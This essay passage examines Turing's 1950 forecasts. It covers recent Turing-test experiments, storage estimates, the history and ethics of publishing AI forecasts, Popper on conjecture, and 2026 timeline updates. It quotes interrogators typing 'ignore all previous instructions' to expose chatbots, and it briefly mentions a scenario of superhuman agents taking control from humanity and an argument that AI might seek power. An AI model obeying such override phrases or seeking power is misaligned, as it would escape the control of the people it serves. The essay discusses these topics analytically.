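Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less text to learn from and a colloquial form far from the written one. They registered that prediction before letting 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and a human without a time limit. They asked the model to write its own persona instructions and added only that its answers should match the human's in length. Seventeen final verdicts were right, sixteen were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Judges often took slang as a sign that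 they were talking to the human, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they gave colloquial language as their reason.

The sample is too small to show that people and the model are indistinguishable. It is just large enough to support Turing's weaker prediction, that judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges were right in 17 of 33 verdicts, and the 95 per cent interval for that rate has an upper limit of about 68 per cent. The games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each. The result therefore only modestly challenges Turing's 1952 estimate that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance "with no questions barred".

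Other results are less favourable to the machines. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-player experiments in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into mixed groups where everyone both talked and judged, and found only that people "sometimes" took models for humans. The interrogator's skill also matters. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Experts might still identify the machine regularly, but Turing specified an average interrogator.

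Researchers have also begun to set harder versions of the game. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's messages, and had the author's friends and colleagues question it. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65 per cent, which is within Turing's limit even though they knew the author. But the sample is tiny, and the rules barred personal questions that would have revealed which player was the real author.

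### Storage

The 10⁹ binary digits that Turing thought would be enough for the game equal 125 megabytes. Gray's figures imply that a personal computer in 1999 had about 10 gigabytes of storage, eighty times as much. Most of that was disk space, which counts because Turing included magnetic tracks in the Manchester machine's storage. Gray called the technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic".

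As an estimate of what the game requires, the figure has done less well. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 binary digits each, they take up

405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits,

or 810 gigabytes. That is about 6,500 times Turing's figure, though still within the range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ that he quoted for the brain.

This doesn't prove Turing wrong, because Meta did not design LLaMa to win a five-minute game in as little memory as possible. Most of what it stores, such as programming languages and case law, doesn't help it pass for a shy teenager. Perhaps somebody could write a good enough player that fits in 125 megabytes, in which case his prediction would have been true in 2000 without anyone knowing. ELIZA needs a tiny fraction of that space and came within three percentage points of the target with the Prolific volunteers.

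### Whether people say that machines think

Turing also predicted that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but in 1999 Gray wrote that "few people characterize computers as intelligent". This was one man's impression, but as a computer scientist who wanted machine intelligence to succeed, he had no reason to understate its progress.

The word "thinking" has since become common in talk about machines. OpenAI and Google have both put it in the names of models, although a company's name for its own product is poor evidence of what other people believe. Scholars are still wary of such words. Segersven and Henttonen put "think" in quotation marks when they describe Turing's question. Wellyanto and colleagues do the same with "understanding" when they write about language models, but in the next paragraph they ask whether a machine can "think like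 me" without putting the verb itself in quotation marks. A person can probably say in casual talk that a chatbot is thinking and hear no objection, but anyone who defends the claim in an argument is still likely to meet one.

Some of those objections are about consciousness rather than thinking. A person can believe that a machine thinks, in the sense that it works through problems, but does not feel anything. Jefferson combined the two in 1949 when he demanded a sonnet written from emotions the machine felt. Turing's forecast mentions only thinking, so a poll on whether chatbots are conscious would not test it.

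Gonçalves argues that Turing chose average interrogators so that success in the game would mark a wider change in how the public saw machines. If so, Turing expected his two predictions to come true together, and they have not. He had suggested a reason in a 1948 report. Whether we regard something as intelligent, he wrote, depends no less on "our own state of mind and training" than on the thing itself, and we are less tempted to regard it as intelligent once we can explain its behaviour. Researchers now use the term "AI effect" for a version of this, in which people think a task needs intelligence until a machine manages it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of his own results that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He may well be right, since only 12 per cent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, but the AI effect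 would also lead one to expect his comment.

### Whether these experiments count

Gonçalves thinks none of these contests is what Turing had in mind, because the imitation game was a thought experiment and a machine built specially to pass does not qualify. He blames Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, for turning a question about whether machines can learn into one about how easily people are fooled. His rule would disqualify ELIZA and Goostman. It is less clear whether it would disqualify the language models, which learned to converse from text but played best with a persona that Jones and Bergen had selected after trying five prompts on seven models. Gonçalves accepts that such models can pass. The Finnish experiment, where the model wrote its own part, comes closer to meeting his condition.

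Turing called for an experiment at the end of the century, which is a reason to accept these results, and his forecast of 70 per cent after five minutes makes little sense unless somebody can count the verdicts. Gonçalves's rule may be a fair condition for calling a machine intelligent, but Turing's prediction about the game does not include it.

### Whether the conjecture suggested useful research

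Turing valued conjectures because they "suggest useful lines of research", and there is good evidence that early AI researchers used his paper. Gonçalves quotes John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, who in 1956 called "the Turing definition of thinking" a "strong criterion". In 1955 they, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester had defined the problem of AI as getting a machine to do what "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Minsky described Turing's test in almost the same terms in a 2013 interview. In a 1967 book, he called Turing's paper "brilliant" and said it satisfactorily refuted many objections to thinking machines.

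These men took from Turing a way to define their goal and a set of replies to critics. These quotations don't show that they took up his dates or his child machine, and Gonçalves says that McCarthy and Minsky never contemplated running the game. The prediction itself more clearly suggested research to Gray, who quoted it in full, made winning the game one of his dozen long-term goals for computing, and derived three more from it: machines that could hear, speak and see as well as a person. The Loebner Prize, which Minsky thought "unproductive", also grew out of Turing's paper, so the paper suggested some poor lines of research as well.

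Modern language models resemble the child machine in some ways. Both start with a fairly simple structure and acquire most of their ability by learning. Gonçalves goes further and says that Turing conjectured the sudden improvement such models show past certain thresholds of size and data, citing Turing's comparison with an atomic pile. This reading is generous, because Turing only asked whether one idea could set off a train of others in a machine, as it does in some people. Gonçalves also concedes that some of these sudden improvements come from the method of scoring, since a sum is marked either right or wrong.

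Language models also differ greatly from Turing's child machine. Turing imagined a teacher bringing up one machine much like a child, while developers train language models on enormous collections of text, using an amount of energy that Gonçalves calls unsustainable. Above all, the resemblance is not evidence that Turing influenced these models. Gonçalves documents what McCarthy and Minsky said about Turing, but cites nothing to show that the inventors of today's language models got their methods from the child machine.

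## The passage in arguments over speculative AI forecasts

The conjecture passage would suit anyone who publishes forecasts about AI, but few forecasters seem to quote it. Writers on the subject cite other parts of Turing's paper. Armstrong and Sotala begin a study of AI predictions with his forecast for 2000. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Turing's curt dismissal of people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves discusses both of Turing's predictions from page 442 but not the defence that follows them. These choices don't show what the writers think of the defence.

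The clearest exception is *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, which the computer scientist Barbara Grosz wrote for the centenary of Turing's birth (Grosz, 2012). Its epigraph is the last sentence of the passage, about useful lines of research. Grosz credits the imitation game with "untold numbers of important research questions", though she thought no machine had yet succeeded at it. She suggests a new goal, a computer that can work with a human team on a long and difficult task. She argues that people now use computers in networks and groups, and that ordinary language serves cooperation rather than winning a game.

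Grosz uses the sentence to praise a research goal, so leaving out Turing's proviso does little harm. Readers are unlikely to mistake her proposal for an established fact, and she marks her guesses about Turing with "I expect" and "I would hope". But a forecaster who copied the sentence from her article would get Turing's praise of conjectures without the proviso.

Quotation websites include Turing's condition that conjectures be clearly distinguished from proved facts, but leave out that he was defending a forecast about machines, so he appears to be making a general remark about science. The version on Quotewise, for example, starts at "The popular view", as the Turing Digital Archive's does.

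### The case for publishing

Forecasters could draw a good argument for publishing speculation from the passage. Nobody can prove today what AI will be like in ten years, so a rule that scientists should publish only established facts would forbid every forecast, including forecasts of little change. Yet people have to decide now what to study and prepare for, and they will rely on some picture of the future even if nobody publishes one. Publishing a forecast with its reasons lets others correct it, and if the forecast also helps someone decide what to measure or build, it may be worth publishing even if it turns out to be wrong.

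This argument is strongest where waiting does the most harm. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that making an advanced AI safe will always take longer than making the AI, so researchers cannot wait for certainty about the danger. One objection he collects, which he calls "Keep it Quiet", is that public talk of AI risk may cost the field its funding or bring on regulation. He reports that senior researchers raised a similar worry about a paper he wrote with Federico Pistono in 2016. Turing's remark that concealing beliefs serves no useful purpose directly answers this worry.

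Turing wrote in 1950 that no harm can result from conjectures if they are clearly distinguished from proved facts. This is less reassuring when applied to the paper on how somebody might create a malevolent AI, because calling such ideas conjectures does not stop a reader from trying them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, treats the question of harm as open. It asks what "information hazards" (harms from spreading information) AI forecasts carry, and how to decide which forecasting data to release.

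### Early promises and the Lighthill report

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known early forecasts in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon and Newell called these statements predictions, which satisfies Turing's proviso. They were less careful about the present, stating as fact the disputed claim that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

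Other researchers had similar hopes. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016), says that John McCarthy started an AI project at Stanford in 1963 with the "then-plausible goal" of reaching full machine intelligence within ten years. Some of this optimism may have come from the idea that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellect. The idea suggested research, but the machine that won in 1997 could only play chess. Turing counts the research that a conjecture suggests as a benefit, but he does not mention the better research people might have done instead.

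In Britain the disappointment led to funding cuts. The Science Research Council, a public funding body, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. After the cuts that followed, serious work continued at only a few universities. The British researchers who lost support had not made Simon and Newell's predictions, so the early optimism sometimes hurt people who had not expressed it.

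It is hard to say how far the forecasts caused the cuts, because Lighthill also had a technical objection that applied whether or not researchers had made predictions. Programs that handled small problems failed on larger ones, since the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 ways to take five steps but ten billion ways to take ten.

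A defender of Turing can reply that a promise to a funder is not a labelled conjecture, so researchers who made such promises broke his proviso. This fairly answers much of Lighthill's complaint, but it does not cover the dated predictions of Simon and Newell, who said plainly that they were predicting. They did not say how confident they were, and Turing's proviso did not require them to. A stricter proviso would require the author to give odds as well, though Turing gave none for either of his forecasts.

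Publishing the early forecasts also had a benefit that Turing doesn't mention, because sceptics could challenge the optimists' beliefs only once they were public. Yampolskiy, who has little patience with most sceptics, credits the early ones with tempering the field's predictions and so improving the research that got funded.

### Grba's objection

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, worries about a different kind of harm. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes an AI industry with "a thriving culture of overstating and overpromising". He says institutes close to the industry help spread its speculations, and eager journalists sensationalise them. His main target is existential risk studies, which examines threats to human survival. He complains that its scholars would rather contemplate AI than calamities for which there is plenty of data.

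Much of what Grba dislikes would violate Turing's proviso. He says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treats the possibility of AI far beyond human ability as "obviously plausible" and never explains how it would come about. If so, Bostrom presented a conjecture as if it needed no support. But Bostrom spends a chapter on possible routes, so the charge is unfair. Grba also says there is "no reason to believe" that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom makes a different claim, that such software might seek power as a means to its goal. Grba's own claim is also a conjecture about future machines, though he does not label it as one.

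His point about attention is stronger, because labelling a forecast as conjecture doesn't answer it. Researchers and money that go to a hypothetical danger are not available for a present one. Whether that leaves the world worse off depends on whether the hypothetical danger is real, which the two sides dispute. Yampolskiy fears that people who dismiss AI risk will delay safeguards, and compares them to people who deny climate change.

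Yampolskiy's paper also shows how easily a writer can stop labelling a conjecture as one. He grants that there is weaker evidence of risk from future superintelligent systems than from existing ones, and that nobody can test systems that do not exist. Later he calls the legitimacy of risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable", and a reader who saw only that statement would miss the earlier caveats.

### When other people repeat a forecast

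An author who labels a conjecture as such still relies on others to repeat the label. People have turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark that he never set. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) notes that he gave quite concrete conditions and that people who invoke him often leave them out. Armstrong and Sotala, for instance, shorten the forecast to a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000, omitting the five minutes of questioning, the average interrogator and the word "possible".

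Turing once said that thinking machines would not die and could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". A post published by Oxford University Press (2018) argues that he was mocking fears of such machines, and that he signalled this by citing *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satire. Readers who see the remark without the reference to Butler could easily take it for a prediction.

A recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows AI development over a few years, until superhuman agents can take control from humanity. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected this to happen by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to say that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

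Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with smaller chances for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of that year is only 25 per cent, and the cumulative chance does not pass 50 per cent until 2029. A newspaper could report either "2027" or "2029" from the same forecast, and readers would form quite different expectations.

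Authors can reduce the risk of a forecast being quoted without its odds by putting the odds in the title, as the sceptical paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They can also correct misreadings, as the *AI 2027* team did, though a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original.

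A forecast can do harm even if everybody repeats it accurately. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", because in the legend Oedipus's father brings about the prophecy by trying to escape it. An AI company that reads that its rivals will soon automate their research has a reason to hurry, and may then take less care. Even if the company knows the forecast is uncertain, a 30 per cent chance of losing a race could be enough to make it hurry. Turing's claim that "no harm can result" is therefore too strong, even when writers distinguish conjectures from proved facts as he asks.

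### Popper on facts and conjectures

The proviso assumes that a writer can tell proved facts from conjectures. In mathematics this is usually possible. Fermat's last theorem was a conjecture for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Popper denied that the empirical sciences can prove their theories. As *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) summarises his view, scientists can never finally verify a universal statement about the world, only corroborate it for the time being. Even after a million sightings of black crows, one white crow would refute the claim that all crows are black.

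*On the Nature of Science* takes this further and allows only three empirical facts: that I think, that I exist and that I observe. By that standard Turing's condition would be useless, because an honest author would have to label almost every sentence a conjecture, and the label would no longer help readers tell the date of a battle from a guess about the year 2100.

Scientists can manage with a looser standard. *A simple model of scientific progress* (2016) recommends that they say all the best current theories of the relevant phenomena imply a claim, instead of calling it a scientific fact. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) treats a claim as a conjecture until researchers agree on it. One of its examples is the claim that a certain enzyme activity of two proteins, BRCA1 and BARD1, is necessary for suppressing tumours. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence, so some researchers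 reason as though the claim were true and others as though it were false.

On this reading, the proviso requires authors to label as conjecture whatever their informed colleagues still dispute. Turing's phrase "well-established fact" fits this reading better than his "proved facts". Checking for dispute among colleagues also helps authors test their own certainty, which they need to do because people can hold a conjecture as firmly as any fact. Turing might have been more careful about telepathy if he had asked how many scientists agreed with him.

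Popper also held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Read strictly as a claim about what is possible, the game prediction fails this test, because no failed program can refute it. But *Solving the Problem of Induction* (2023) objects that astrology is falsifiable too, and that tests have refuted it. A forecaster therefore has to say what would show the forecast to be wrong, and the forecast has to survive that test.

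Forecasts that come with odds need a further step, since an event with a 20 per cent chance will sometimes happen. One answer is to make several and count. The author of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year, in areas from video games to mathematics, giving five of them a chance of about 80 per cent and five about 20 per cent. If those odds are right, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true. If the predictions are also independent, the chance that three or more of the harder five come true is

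10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 per cent, so that result would suggest that the author had expected too little. The evidence would be weaker in practice, because one general advance in AI could make several of the predictions come true together.

Popper made a more basic objection to long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later. Predicting the content of a discovery already amounts to making it. The argument bears on AI forecasts, which are largely forecasts of discoveries. But a forecaster who doesn't know the solution to a problem can still expect somebody to find it, as Turing did when he predicted a program that he did not know how to write.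 Popper accepted that his argument leaves room for some social predictions. It gives good reason to distrust detailed stories about how AI will develop, but less reason to distrust an estimate that extends a measured trend.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project now revises its forecasts several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, it reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its second-quarter update, it reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that better modelling and evidence had made its forecasters somewhat more confident.

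These forecasts meet the proviso better than Turing's did, because a forecaster who gives a median date is saying that the event is about as likely to happen before that date as after it. The forecasts have also prompted research, including a model that uses measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The Automated Coder milestone is harder to check than it looks, though, since no company is likely to face that choice, and outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer. Frequent revision also makes the forecasts harder to judge. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but anyone who judges only the latest version will always find it close to current events, so the fair method is to keep and score every version.

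Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6.

The forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. A company that planned its defences around their median forecast would have underestimated AI's hacking ability.

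Forecasts can mislead people by predicting too little as well as too much, though critics of speculation tend to worry about the second. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* cites a 1920 New York Times editorial that declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. The editorial presented a mistake about physics as a fact. Turing's condition applies equally to people who predict that something will not happen.

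In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change than the AI Futures Project does. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations can change only so fast, however capable the technology becomes. This is also a conjecture, and it is useful because it leads them to recommend policies that make society more resilient. It is harder to test than a forecast with a date. Rapid change across many industries soon after a jump in ability would count against it, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably dispute how rapid the change must be and how many industries it must affect.

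The test scores that Epoch AI collected do not show which of these two views is right. A model can get much better at mathematics problems before many organisations have changed how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every score without changing their minds.

A good record on one question does not automatically carry over to another. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 experts seemed to have predicted the next several years of AI remarkably well. Only one of their 90 per cent ranges had failed, because AI had still not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. The author was close to awe until a second survey, in 2022, cast doubt on the experts' foresight. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo assesses an essay he wrote in 2021. If he was right about the technology of 2026, that is a reason to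 take his next dates seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for the ending of *AI 2027*, which depends on what superhuman systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.
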